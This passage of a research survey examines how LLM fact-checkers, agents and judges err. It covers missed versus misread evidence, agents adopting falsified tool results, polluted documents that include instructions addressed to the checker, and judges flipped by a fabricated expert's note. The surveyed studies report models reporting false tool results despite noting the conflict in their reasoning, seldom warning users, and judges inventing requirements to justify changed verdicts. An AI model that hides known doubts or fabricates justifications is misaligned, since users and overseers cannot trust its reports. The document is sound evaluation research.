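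Access to an interpreter also doesn't guarantee good programs. In *AutoPyVerifier* (2026), a language model drafts checking functions, and a search procedure revises and combines them to find a small set whose joint approval best predicts whether an output is right. On tests of mathematics, coding, instruction following and function calling, the refined sets beat the first drafts by up to 55 F1 points. Giving the refined functions to a language model as a tool improved its accuracy by up to 17 points. Both figures are best cases, but they suggest that two judges with the same interpreter can differ greatly in what their checks catch. TIR-Judge is limited to three programs per question and has no such search to improve them.

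## Tracing a fact-checker's errors from search to verdict

When a judge that searches gives a wrong verdict, it may have missed the evidence, or it may have found the evidence and misread it. More searching helps only with missed evidence, and an accuracy score does not show which error occurred. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) therefore follows the evidence for 293 claims from search to verdict. Of these claims, 100 came from FEVER, 100 from AVeriTeC, and 93 from FEVER 2.0, which adds claims written to trip up fact-checking systems. The same open model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, controlled the searches and judged the results.

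### An easy search and a hard one

Pavlíček and colleagues checked every claim twice. The first time, the system searched only passages that the datasets' annotators had marked as evidence. There were 46 passages for all the FEVER claims and 52 for FEVER 2.0, while each AVeriTeC claim had its own set of one to ten questions and answers written by annotators. Almost any search of so few passages finds the right one, so the remaining errors must come from later steps. The second time, the system searched all of FEVER's copy of Wikipedia (20.8 million passages) or, for each AVeriTeC claim, that claim's archived web pages (about 550,000 passages on average).

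The search program ranks up to 40 passages and selects at most eight for the judge, which sees only these and the claim. To decide whether the judge had received enough, Pavlíček and colleagues compared the selected passages with the annotations. FEVER's annotators sometimes recorded several alternative sets of sentences, each sufficient by itself. The evidence is complete (C = 1) if

A ⊆ P for at least one A in 𝒜

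where 𝒜 contains the alternative sets and P is the set of annotated sentences that reached the judge. Complete evidence in this sense is what the annotators considered sufficient, and they could have been wrong.

### Five ways to control the search

Some claims need several facts. To check that the founder of Acme, an invented company, was born in France, a system may have to learn that Mira founded it, that she was born in Alder, and that Alder is in France. Pavlíček and colleagues compared five ways of searching for such facts:

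- A single search uses the claim itself as the query.
- A gate lets the model read the results and request another search if something is missing, such as the country Alder is in.
- A question ledger has the model write up to three questions in advance, search for each, and search again for those still open.
- A dependency controller puts the questions in order and inserts each answer into the next query, after a program has checked the answer against a quotation from the source.
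- A tool agent chooses its own searches and decides which passages to read and pass on.

The table gives each accuracy figure for the small collections first, then the one for the full collections. The calls shown were made with the small collections.

| Search method | FEVER (%) | FEVER 2.0 (%) | AVeriTeC (%) | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 81.0 → 62.0 | 74.2 → 57.0 | 65.0 → 36.0 | 1.0–1.1 |
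| Gate | 81.0 → 65.0 | 68.8 → 55.9 | 65.0 → 34.0 | 2.1–2.5 |
| Question ledger | 81.0 → 63.0 | 69.9 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 37.0 | 4.4–4.6 |
| Tool agent | 80.0 → 66.0 | 66.7 → 51.6 | 65.0 → 42.0 | 4.3–7.2 |
| Dependency controller | 67.0 (small only) | 51.6 (small only) | 45.0 (small only) | 7.9–9.8 |

With the small collections, a single search gave the judge complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The other methods used two to nine times as many model calls and brought no consistent gain, because there was almost no evidence left to find. For 273 of the 293 claims, the gate ended up sending the judge exactly the same text as the single search did.

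Many of the small differences in the table are noise. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated the single search, the judge changed its verdict on 20 claims, even though it received identical text for every claim and they had set the model to give the same output each time. They therefore do not treat gaps of up to four points as evidence that one method is better.

The dependency controller was clearly worse, partly because of the scoring. A claim counted as an error if the controller failed to produce a valid plan or intermediate answer, even though the judge still gave a verdict. The result is stronger evidence about this controller with a small model than about the idea of ordering the questions.

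### The rules that overturn verdicts

Along with its verdict, the judge marks whether each passage supports or refutes the claim, gives a confidence for each mark, reports how much of the claim the evidence covers, and writes an explanation. A program then applies four validation rules and changes the verdict to "not enough information" if it fails any of them.

- At least one passage must point the same way as a supported or refuted verdict, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
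- A supported verdict requires the judge to report that the evidence covers the claim.
- If passages point in opposite directions, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence", and that verdict requires passages on both sides.
- If the claim contains a phrase such as "said", "declared" or "according to", a second model call checks whether the passages establish who said what and when.

One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search returned the annotated sentence, which states that the holiday honours those contributions. The judge marked the passage as refuting the claim and concluded the same in its explanation, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. Since no passage supported the claim, the first rule changed the verdict to "not enough information".

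The rule caught a real contradiction and prevented a false pass, so a reader is arguably better off with the abstention. But the judge's reply already contained the correct answer. The same contradiction occurred on five claims in this test, and taking the verdict from the passage marks would have given the right label every time.

### Errors made with the evidence in hand

With a single search of the small collections, the system got 78 claims wrong, and the judge had complete evidence for 56 of them. The most common error, made on 34 claims, was to answer "not enough information" when the correct label was "supported" or "refuted". The evidence was complete for 33 of these. The judge answered "not enough information" on 15 of the 33, and a validation rule overturned a definite verdict on the other 18.

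The judge often abstained because no passage stated the answer outright. For example, it abstained on the claim that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film, even though a passage called it science fiction. On AVeriTeC, it did not treat a claim as refuted when the claim came from a satirical website, and it failed to divide two stated numbers to check a percentage. Pavlíček and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's language model, sort these cases by reason, and no one independently checked the sorting.

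Some of these abstentions reflect a stricter standard of proof than the annotators used, rather than a misreading. A science-fiction film can also be a horror film, and FEVER's own guidelines advised the same caution about Shakira's citizenship. In these cases, instructions stating which inferences are allowed might help more than another search.

Only ten of the 18 verdicts that the rules overturned had been correct. Across all 293 claims, the rules changed 24 verdicts, making ten right answers wrong and five wrong answers right. The other nine were wrong both before and after. On AVeriTeC, accuracy fell from 71% to 65%, just below the 66% that a program would score by always answering "refuted". The system's balanced accuracy was 57.6%, still far above the 25% that such a program would get.

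The check on reported speech caused seven of the ten harmful changes. It ran on a claim that the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County "had been declared" by a certain date, and blocked a correct refutation. It also ran on "35% of revenue goes to states", because the program treated "states" as a verb. A better trigger would fix such mistakes, but from the accuracy score alone, the judge would have seemed too cautious.

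### What changed with the full collections

With the full collections, the single search's accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. More searching could have helped, since the first search had failed to find complete evidence for 19 Wikipedia claims. But the gate and the ledger completed the evidence for at most three more claims in any dataset. Pavlíček and colleagues later repeated the comparison with the model kept loaded throughout, which made its replies more consistent. In that run the gate gained one to four points over the single search, far less than the accuracy lost with the full collections.

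The tool agent now made eight to eleven model calls per claim, yet it gave the judge complete evidence for only 43 FEVER claims, compared with 54 for the single search. Its six-point lead on AVeriTeC and five-point deficit on FEVER 2.0 could both be due to chance. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 1.5 points below the single search, with a 95% interval from 5.2 points below to 2.1 above.

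The single-search system's fall on the Wikipedia claims came entirely from those whose correct label was "not enough information", where it went from 49 right out of 65 to 14. Missed evidence does not explain this, because the system labelled 101 of the 128 claims with annotated evidence correctly in both conditions. The small collections contained nothing on the subject of 39 of the 65 claims, so abstaining was easy. Once the judge could read related pages, it usually gave a definite verdict. Some of those verdicts may be right, since FEVER's annotators sometimes missed evidence, but Pavlíček and colleagues did not check.

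On AVeriTeC, the two conditions also differ in the kind of evidence. The small collections held annotators' answers, which often come close to stating the verdict, while the full ones held web pages. Of the 99 claims with cited pages, 60 had at least one page missing from the archive. For the other 39, correct verdicts still fell from 26 with the small collections to 13 with the full ones. The judge's text included material from all the cited pages for only six of these 39 claims, so the search usually missed at least one page that was in the archive.

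### Ten judges and the limits of one small model

Pavlíček and colleagues also gave ten judges, with 9 to 122 billion parameters, the same passages for each claim. Of the 215 claims that should have been supported or refuted, between 17 and 82 ended as "not enough information", depending on the judge. The 9B Qwen model had the fewest and the 122B Qwen model had 28, so size alone did not remove the problem. Most of these abstentions came from the judges themselves. Eight of the ten judges produced contradictions like the one about Labor Day.

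The effect of validation varied much more. With the rules, the 9B model gave four more correct verdicts, and Muse Glimmer, a 30B model, gave fifteen fewer. This run used an earlier prompt and left out the check on reported speech, which explains why the 9B model gained here. Pavlíček and colleagues also did not trace whether these passages were complete, so the test cannot show how many abstentions were reading mistakes. They did not run the search controllers with any other model, and a larger one might write better queries.

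A model can also search successfully but not read the evidence it finds. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested models on 225 facts that had changed after the models were trained. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, answered from search-result previews without opening a page 53.6% of the time. In one case it confirmed that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, five months after Enrique Lores had replaced him.

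Gemma-4-31b's errors on 50 claims about sports came from not reading the right page, while the smaller qwen3-8b also made errors with the page in its prompt. Gemma-4-31b accepted the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the page itself, and in all 14 cases it had opened no page. When Walters and colleagues put the page in its prompt, it made no such errors. For qwen3-8b, the errors fell only from 16 to 8 out of 49. They traced qwen3-8b's internal predictions in failed cases and found that a footballer's new club ranked ahead at first, but the old one overtook it in the final layers.

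Whether errors come mostly from search or from reasoning also depends on the task. In a test of financial AI systems, *FinRCA-Bench* (2026) counts 95 failures to retrieve the evidence and 15 failures to reason from sufficient evidence. *MemTrace* (2026) reports the reverse for systems that answer questions from long-term memory, where most errors occurred even though a simple search could reach the evidence. FinRCA-Bench also lists 254 correct answers based on incomplete evidence, so a right answer does not show that the search worked.

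### PolitiFact claims, with and without the verdict

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, attribute models' errors mainly to missing evidence. They tested 15 models on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the models with macro F1, which has a maximum of 1. It combines precision and recall for each label and averages the six results, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

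Without search, the models scored between 0.14 and 0.38, and longer reasoning added little. DeVerna and colleagues describe the gains from web search as moderate, but the results differed sharply by provider. With search, GPT-4o rose from 0.26 to 0.76 and GPT-4o mini from 0.23 to 0.57, while Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 0.32 to 0.27. Gemini almost never cited a page, which may mean its searches found little of use.

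Part of GPT-4o's gain probably came from finding the answer already written. In 46% of its replies, it linked to the PolitiFact article on the claim it was checking, which is the leaked evidence that Glockner and colleagues warned about. *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023) avoided the most direct leak by removing PolitiFact pages from the search results. DeVerna and colleagues describe the paper's results on the six-point scale as low and inconsistent, even with search.

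DeVerna and colleagues then gave the models three to nine summaries of PolitiFact articles, chosen from a database for their similarity to the claim. This raised macro F1 by 233% on average, and GPT-4o without web search reached 0.90. They conclude that models are limited by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it.

The experiment can't support such a broad conclusion, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. When a model was given six summaries, they included the one about the claim itself 98% of the time. The model therefore only had to recognise the right summary and copy its verdict, whereas AVeriTeC's annotators and Pavlíček's judge had to infer a verdict from evidence. The experiment does show that a searchable archive of past fact-checks is useful when an old claim returns.

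The smallest model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, labelled only 41% of claims correctly when given six summaries, even though its prompt usually contained the verdict. GPT-4o with both web search and summaries labelled 92% of claims correctly, but it recognised only 64% of the "Pants on Fire" claims.

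## What models do when a tool returns something false

Pavlíček and colleagues traced errors in finding and reading evidence. But a tool can also return a false result that looks normal, such as an outdated page or a number from a faulty program, so a judge can search well, read carefully and still reach the wrong verdict.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered the results of three tools and recorded what 14 models did with them. The models acted as agents rather than judges, answering questions, summarising documents and doing arithmetic.

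### Adoption and override

With web search, the models answered 418 factual questions from FreshQA, a dataset that sorts questions by how quickly their answers change. For a question about the German chancellor, the altered results named Olaf Scholz, who had left office. The second tool was a sub-agent, another model that summarises a document on request. One altered summary described the Transformer, a neural-network design known for using attention, as using convolution instead. With the code executor, the models solved 300 arithmetic problems. The altered outputs ranged from half to twice the size of the correct answer, and 50% of them had the wrong sign.

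Yang and colleagues measured two rates:

adoption rate = runs whose final answer uses the false content / runs in which a tool returned it

override rate = the adoption rate on items that the model gets right without the tool

A model counted as getting an item right if at least two of its three attempts without the tool were correct. The second rate matters because a model is not always at fault for adopting a false result. A model that has never seen a paper has little reason to doubt a plausible summary of it.

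The table shows averages across the 14 models for plausible falsehoods.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

No model resisted false outputs from all three tools, and a model could adopt them even on a task it did well without the tool. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems without the tool but adopted 60.4% of the tool's false outputs. Muse Glimmer was about as good at arithmetic and adopted only 4.9% of the false outputs there, but it adopted 67.7% of the false search results.

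Preferring a search result to memory is often sensible, since facts such as who holds an office change. But the override rate for search was also above one half for facts that never change. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but after reading altered search results, several switched to Albert II, a monkey whose flight never reached orbit.

The models adopted less plausible falsehoods less often. When the search results gave an answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the German chancellor, the models adopted it in 12.6% of cases. They adopted invented names and impossible numbers in 36.9% of cases, perhaps because a model can't easily rule out a name it has never seen.

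Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on 90 of the search questions. These stronger models adopted between 48.9% and 59.3% of the plausible falsehoods and had override rates of 33.3% to 40.0%. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 13.6% to 54.5%. The models also answered each question only once without search, so some of the answers counted as known may have been lucky guesses.

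The highest rates came from a test with long documents, in which the models could read only a sub-agent's report. The override rate was 91.9%, but the models got only 40.3% of the four-option multiple-choice questions right without the report. Some of their correct answers were probably guesses, and it is reasonable to give up a guess after reading a report.

### Doubting a result and reporting it anyway

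Some models used false tool results in their answers even though their reasoning mentioned a conflict. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning of six models in runs where the final answer used the false content. For two Qwen models, whose full reasoning was available, the reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% and 96.0% of these runs with the code executor, and the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2%. None of the smaller model's 355 answers contained a warning to the user, and 12 of the larger model's 173 did.

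The label "conflict" also covered remarks about rounding or formatting, so it overstates how often the models suspected a false result. Mentions of the correct value are stronger evidence, because in those runs the model's notes already contained the right answer.

Across search and code, only 4.2% of the answers that used false content warned the user. Without Muse Glimmer, which warned in about half of such search answers, the figure was 1.5%. A judge that returns only a verdict could likewise leave doubts unreported, so a record of its reasoning would help anyone who has to rely on the verdict.

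### Instructions and reliability labels

Yang and colleagues tested three instructions that could be added to the prompt, using six of the models. The table shows how often the models adopted plausible falsehoods, and the last column shows how each instruction affected accuracy when the search results were true.

| Added instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code | Accuracy with true search results |
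|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% | 94.2% |
| Compare results with what you know | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% | 90.9% |
| Verify conflicting results with more tool calls | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% | 94.2% |
| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% | 93.3% |

Asking models to verify results gave the best balance. They accepted fewer false results from all three tools and lost almost no accuracy when the results were true. Telling models to compare results with their own knowledge worked better for search and summaries, but also made them reject some true results.

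In the experiment, every new search returned the same false answer, and the code executor changed every number for a given problem by the same factor. More calls to the same tool therefore provided little new evidence, although a model could have exposed the faulty executor by running a sum whose answer it already knew.

Reliability labels helped less. When Yang and colleagues marked the false search results as "Low" reliability and told the models to consider the label, the models still used the results 70.3% of the time. They used them 74.9% of the time when the label was "High" and 75.4% of the time with no label or instruction.

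Further training did not solve the problem either. Training on pairs of responses, one resisting the false result and one adopting it, lowered adoption by at most 4.7 points. The model with that reduction also became 1.7 points less accurate when the tool's results were true.

### What carries over to a judge

A judge with tools relies on their results, so it can accept a false one for the same reasons an agent can. When Li and colleagues altered the tool results that Themis received, its scores changed accordingly. The rates for agents may not apply to judges, because a judge also has an answer to compare with the result.

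A judge that trusts a false tool result fails a correct answer that contradicts it. If the answer contains the same falsehood as the result, the judge is likely to pass the answer. This could easily happen when the model that wrote the answer used the same search engine or database as the judge.

How the judge receives a result may matter too. In Yang and colleagues' arithmetic test, six models adopted false outputs in 40.2% of cases when they ran the code themselves, but in only 1.8% when the user supplied the same outputs. The two conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of how the result arrived. For search, the source of the text made little difference. TIR-Judge runs its own code, while the model that gives the Evaluation Agent's verdict reads results that other calls have produced.

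In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) tested models that were checking answers about a historical archive. The archive's research assistant had a search tool that could return at most 20 documents. A search for 1920 matched 4,772 documents, but the tool's output began "Found 20 document(s)". Jeffries wrote a false answer stating that the archive had exactly 20 such documents. When he asked three models whether the tool's output supported it, all three said yes.

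He gave the three models 30 such answers, covering three kinds of misleading text, and each model accepted all 30, for 90 false passes out of 90. After he rewrote the tool's text to include the missing facts, each model rejected all 30. The new text left little room for doubt, since it stated that 4,752 more documents matched, but the models could not have learned this from the original text.

Supplying the facts was not always enough. In another test, Jeffries had two models each judge 46 false answers that agents had written. When he asked whether the tool's output supported the answer, they accepted 96% without the missing facts and 61% with them. When he asked whether the answer was correct, they accepted 98% without the facts and none with them. A judge that checks only for support may be following its instructions when it accepts a false answer.

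Judges can also trust a source too little. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told 13 judges to grade answers against a reference answer, which the researchers had sometimes replaced with a wrong one. The judges were supposed to follow the reference anyway, as a judge must when a fact has changed since its training. On science questions with randomly chosen wrong references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because it rejected answers that matched the reference.

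Lee and colleagues conclude that using a larger model does not fix this, but their results suggest that reasoning helps. On the same questions, Qwen-3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, while the version that reasons before answering fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. Most judges followed plausible wrong references more readily than random ones, much as Yang and colleagues' agents did with search results. A general instruction to distrust tools could therefore make a judge reject new facts while accepting plausible errors.

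### Fact verification with polluted documents

*GPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how fact-checking methods handle deliberately misleading documents. Its 638 claims cover politics, celebrities, medicine, science, history and everyday life. Each method received three documents per claim and chose one of six labels, ranging from true to false and including "uncertain". Wang and colleagues then replaced one, two or all three documents with polluted ones, which steered the reader away from the correct label.

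The table gives accuracy with GPT-5.4, averaged over four kinds of pollution.

| Method | No polluted documents | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct judgment | 50.2% | 40.9% | 24.2% | 8.3% |
| RAFTS (argues both sides, then decides) | 51.7% | 18.2% | 15.6% | 13.2% |
| SAFE | 49.2% | 24.5% | 16.7% | 4.2% |
| STEEL (weighs the evidence in stages) | 53.9% | 41.4% | 32.8% | 17.8% |

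When one in three documents was polluted, SAFE's accuracy halved, while direct judgment lost about nine points. Splitting a claim into facts does not protect a checker that reads the same misleading document for each fact. RAFTS lost even more accuracy, perhaps because it writes an argument for each side and the polluted document provides material for the wrong side.

Choosing among six labels is hard even with unpolluted evidence, and some errors were small, such as "mostly true" instead of "true". But one polluted document lowered SAFE's score from 82.4 to 60.0 even when nearby labels earned partial credit, so the errors went well beyond confusing similar labels.

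STEEL's accuracy hardly changed when one or two of the documents contained instructions addressed to the checker, but it fell sharply when the documents only misstated facts. Its average accuracy does not show this difference. A defence against suspicious instructions does not help much with ordinary false statements. When all three documents are polluted, a checker can only rely on its own knowledge or decline to trust what it reads, so the test with one polluted document is a better measure of how well a method weighs evidence.

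### When the second check repeats the first

Checking again helps only if the new check can return something different. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, built ToxicBench to test this with agents that answer questions about small data tables. For example, when an agent looks up which store had the highest revenue, the tool returns the right amount with the wrong store's name, although the table is still correct. False results like this lowered a GPT model's success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points in three agent programs.

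Tao and Yin then compared ways of checking answers, using Claude Haiku 4.5 on 118 tasks. The tool returned a false result once, and later calls returned correct results. A single run succeeded on 89% of tasks. Running the task again from the start and taking the second answer raised this to 100%. Showing the second run the first answer and asking it to verify it gave 90%. Adding a checklist of common errors gave 97%.

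The automatic scorer was probably too harsh on verification. On 20 of the tasks, it gave verification 80%, while human graders gave it 100%, the same as a plain second run. Instructed verification may be as good as a second run, but the experiment gives no evidence that it is better. The second run had access to honest results whether or not its instructions mentioned checking.

When the tool could return false results repeatedly, Tao and Yin found 101 cases among 1,572 runs in which an agent made a new check and still adopted the false answer. In 78 of them, every relevant follow-up check had also returned something false. In a controlled test on public tables, corrections also depended on the evidence agents received. Agents corrected the answer in 48 of 48 fresh attempts and 47 of 48 reviews when the second-stage data was accurate, and in none when it was false.

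### Counting tools that agree

Two results confirm each other only to the extent that their errors are independent. For tools A and B that both report a claim as true, independence requires

P(A and B say true | claim false) = P(A says true | claim false) × P(B says true | claim false)

and the same for true claims. Suppose that a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that each tool reports "true" for 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. After one such report, the claim has a 90% chance of being true. After two independent reports the chance is 98.8%. If the second tool merely repeats the first, or both read the same faulty table, the chance stays at 90%, and ten more copies would not raise it.

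Web pages that retell one press release amount to a single source, as do a program and a database query that use the same file. A judge that counts them separately becomes more confident without any new evidence. GPE's designers told their evidence collector to avoid pages with the same origin, and they recorded each document's publisher so that researchers can trace reuse.

Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, studied models that must reconcile several tools. Four detectors labelled each piece of recorded network traffic as harmless or as a type of attack. A language model read each detector's label and reported confidence, then gave its own label. Zhang then made one, two or three detectors report the same wrong label.

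When all four detectors were correct, Qwen2.5-7B was right on every case. The model's accuracy fell to between 64% and 72% when one detector was wrong, and to 7% or 8% when three were wrong. Most of the drop with one wrong detector came from abstentions, which counted as errors but would send the case to a human analyst. With three wrong detectors, the model gave their false label about half the time.

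The models' explanations suggest that they counted how many tools agreed. When they followed a false label, 95% of their explanations cited that number. When they abstained on cases with false evidence, 94% cited conflict between the tools, even if three of the four agreed. Such explanations may not reveal how a model decided, but they fit the verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B also abstained on 63% of cases where honest detectors disagreed, although a statistical rule that weighted each detector by its known accuracy was right at least 99% of the time. These were small open models, and larger ones might weigh the tools better.

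To fix this, Zhang added a check that did not depend on the detectors. It compared the raw traffic measurements with known examples of each type, and the model used the result to choose between the most likely labels. With this check and three detectors wrong, Qwen2.5-7B reached 87% to 88%. But this was close to a best case, because the check alone was right every time.

To test a weaker check, Zhang mislabelled 5% to 30% of its known examples, which lowered the check's own accuracy to between 90% and 59%. The system then repeated the check's mistakes and sometimes overruled four correct detectors. Counting the check as a fifth vote worked better than letting it decide between labels when at most one detector was wrong, but worse when two or more were wrong, because the false votes then matched or outnumbered the correct ones.

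## Judges that inspect an agent's workspace, and how a false note sways them

An agent that edits files or updates a database leaves results in its workspace, meaning the files, programs and records it can change. Its final message may claim success, but a judge with access to the workspace can check that claim. If the task was to move 200 customer records into a database, the judge can count the rows and compare some of them with the instructions.

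### An early workspace judge

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced 55 AI development tasks, such as generating images that contain a hidden word, and divided them into 365 requirements. Three open-source coding agents attempted the tasks. Three human experts graded the results separately, then debated until they reached a consensus, which served as ground truth.

The judge takes one requirement at a time. It maps how the project's files depend on each other, finds the files relevant to the requirement, reads them, and asks a language model whether the agent met the requirement. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the consensus.

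| Agent | Unaided judge | Judge with workspace tools | Average single expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 84.2% | 88.5% | 89.3% |
| GPT-Pilot | 65.3% | 83.9% | 84.9% |
| OpenHands | 60.4% | 90.4% | 85.7% |

The unaided judge rejected most requirements. It passed 11.5% of OpenHands' requirements, while the experts passed 42.9%. A judge that rejected every requirement would have agreed with the experts 57% of the time on OpenHands and 78% on MetaGPT, so the 84.2% in the first row is less impressive than it looks.

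The full evaluation cost about $31 and took two hours, compared with 86.5 hours of expert work. The agents ran on GPT-4o, so the exact figures are now mostly of historical interest, but one design finding is still relevant. Zhuge and colleagues had planned to give the judge a memory of its earlier verdicts and found that this made it less accurate, because one mistake could lead to others.

### The same model with and without tools

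Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *AJ-Bench*, using 516 agent runs on 155 tasks that involved web research, files, databases and office programs. For all but the research tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to recreate the state it had left the computer in, which the judge could then explore.

F1 scores, out of 100, measured how well the judges recognised successful runs. Tools raised the scores of two cheaper models, GPT-5 mini from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. DeepSeek-V3.2 thus slightly outscored Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge without tools, which scored 75.1.

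If half the runs are successful, a judge that passes all of them gets an F1 of 67, so a score of 60 or 70 is lower than it may appear. GPT-5 mini's F1 rose most on presentation tasks, from 45.1 to 76.3. On database tasks it rose only from 65.5 to 67.3, close to what a judge would get by passing everything.

The tools also reduced DeepSeek's false fails but did little or nothing to reduce its false passes. On file tasks, its false fails dropped from 30.5% to 8.6% of the successful runs, but it still passed about 49% of the failed runs, almost the same as without tools. On research tasks that needed several linked searches, its false fails dropped from 49.3% to 17.4%, while its false passes rose from 20.6% to 36.1%. Someone using this judge to catch bad work would benefit much less than they would expect from its F1.

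Tools sometimes made judges worse overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7. When Shi and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini in a different agent program, it scored 51.1 on one set of research tasks, almost ten points lower than without tools.

DeepSeek rarely chose the wrong tool. Most of its errors came from misreading a tool's output or drawing the wrong conclusion from correct evidence. In one task, the agent was told to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder, but it left one copy of each in its original place. The judge found all seven pairs of duplicates but was lenient about what the task required. It considered both readings of the instruction and called the agent's reading defensible, whereas the benchmark's script required both copies to move.

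### Reading a few steps out of more than a hundred

A judge can also go wrong by checking too little. In *PentestJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2025) tested judges on the records of an agent that carries out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a network to find its weaknesses. The records averaged 138 tool calls, too long for some of the models to read at once, so the judge had tools for searching a record and saving notes. It decided whether the agent had met each requirement on a list, and human security experts supplied the ground truth.

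One requirement put an account called "vagrant" off limits, but in some runs the agent attacked it. Weaker open models often read a few tool calls, did not see the account's name, and passed the run. The stronger models searched the whole record for "vagrant" and found the attack.

The weaker judges' method was unlikely to work. If three of 138 calls involved the account, a judge that read five calls at random would miss all three about 89% of the time. It could then conclude only that the account does not appear in those five. One example is enough to show that an agent did something, but a judge has to check the whole record to show that it did not.

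Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest F1, 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a judge that guessed at random scored 0.49. Kimi K2, an open model that Caldwell and colleagues believe was trained on long tasks with tools, reached 0.79. They graded only three runs of the agent, five times each, so small differences between models mean little.

Some judges were too strict instead. Claude Sonnet 4 failed an agent for scanning the network too little, although the requirement was not to repeat scans. More specific requirements fixed this kind of mistake, but they might not help a judge that stops reading too soon.

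### One false sentence from an expert who never existed

In practice, a judge's instructions may include an earlier opinion, such as a reviewer's comment or the result of a cheaper first screening. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested what happens when that opinion is wrong. They used four judges and five datasets: three from AJ-Bench (file, database and linked-search tasks), Terminal-Bench 2.0, and SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix faults in real software. The judges could see each agent's full record and inspect the result with tools. The tools' output was unaltered, unlike in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

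The judge graded each run in two arms. In the uncued arm, it graded the run three times, and the majority verdict counted. In the cued arm, it graded the run three more times with one sentence added to its instructions. If the uncued verdict was a pass, the judge was told that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and was confident that the agent had left some requirements unmet. If it was a fail, the judge was told that the expert was confident the agent had met them all. No expert had reviewed anything, and the added sentence included no reasons.

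The main measure is

harmful flip rate = correct uncued verdicts that became wrong with the note / all correct uncued verdicts

Ground truth came from each dataset's own checks, although some of SWE-bench's tests are flawed. The note always contradicted the verdict the judge gave without it, so it was false in every case this rate counts. The table's last two columns show accuracy over all runs, first without notes and then with a note only where it was false.

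| Judge | Harmful flip rate, average of five datasets | Lowest and highest dataset | Accuracy without notes | Accuracy with false notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40% | 36%–48% | 76.3% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 12%–77% | 72.1% | 54.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27% | 6%–48% | 70.5% | 50.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 3%–27% | 74.7% | 66.8% |

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without notes and the least accurate with them. The highest single figure is Qwen3-235B's 77% on database tasks (36 of 47 verdicts), and the lowest is Sonnet 4.6's on SWE-bench. Sonnet 4.6 had also produced the SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench runs, so it may have been biased toward its own work.

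On four of the five datasets, false notes of failure made judges reject good work more often than false notes of success made them accept bad work. On the linked-search tasks, notes of failure overturned 53% of correct passes, while notes of success overturned 14% of correct fails. SWE-bench was the exception, with rates of 21% and 36% respectively.

Brown and colleagues also tested a hedged note, from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the run but thought the agent might not have finished. It overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average, compared with 31% for the expert's note. Some of the 11% may be chance, because a judge that split two to one without a note could easily reach the opposite verdict on a second attempt. Repeating the test without a note would show how many verdicts change by chance.

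The two Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often in runs where they took more turns to investigate. The correlation was weak (0.21 for Opus 4.7 and 0.23 for Sonnet 4.6), and it was negative for the two open models. Brown and colleagues conclude that prompting the Claude judges to look harder would not fix the problem. Their data can't establish that, because the judges themselves decided how long to investigate. Difficult runs probably take more turns and leave more room for doubt, and a judge that can't find the failure an expert reported may keep looking for it. The results do show that a long investigation doesn't mean a judge has resisted the note.

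### Over-trust, hallucination and under-investigation

Brown and colleagues then compared each harmful flip with the same judge's run without the cue. Three language models sorted the flips into three failure modes by majority vote.

- **Over-trust.** The judge investigates much as before and reaches the same conclusion, then changes its verdict to match the note.
- **Hallucination.** The judge invents a fact or a requirement that justifies the new verdict.
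- **Under-investigation.** The judge searches less well than before and stops at the first sign that the note is right.

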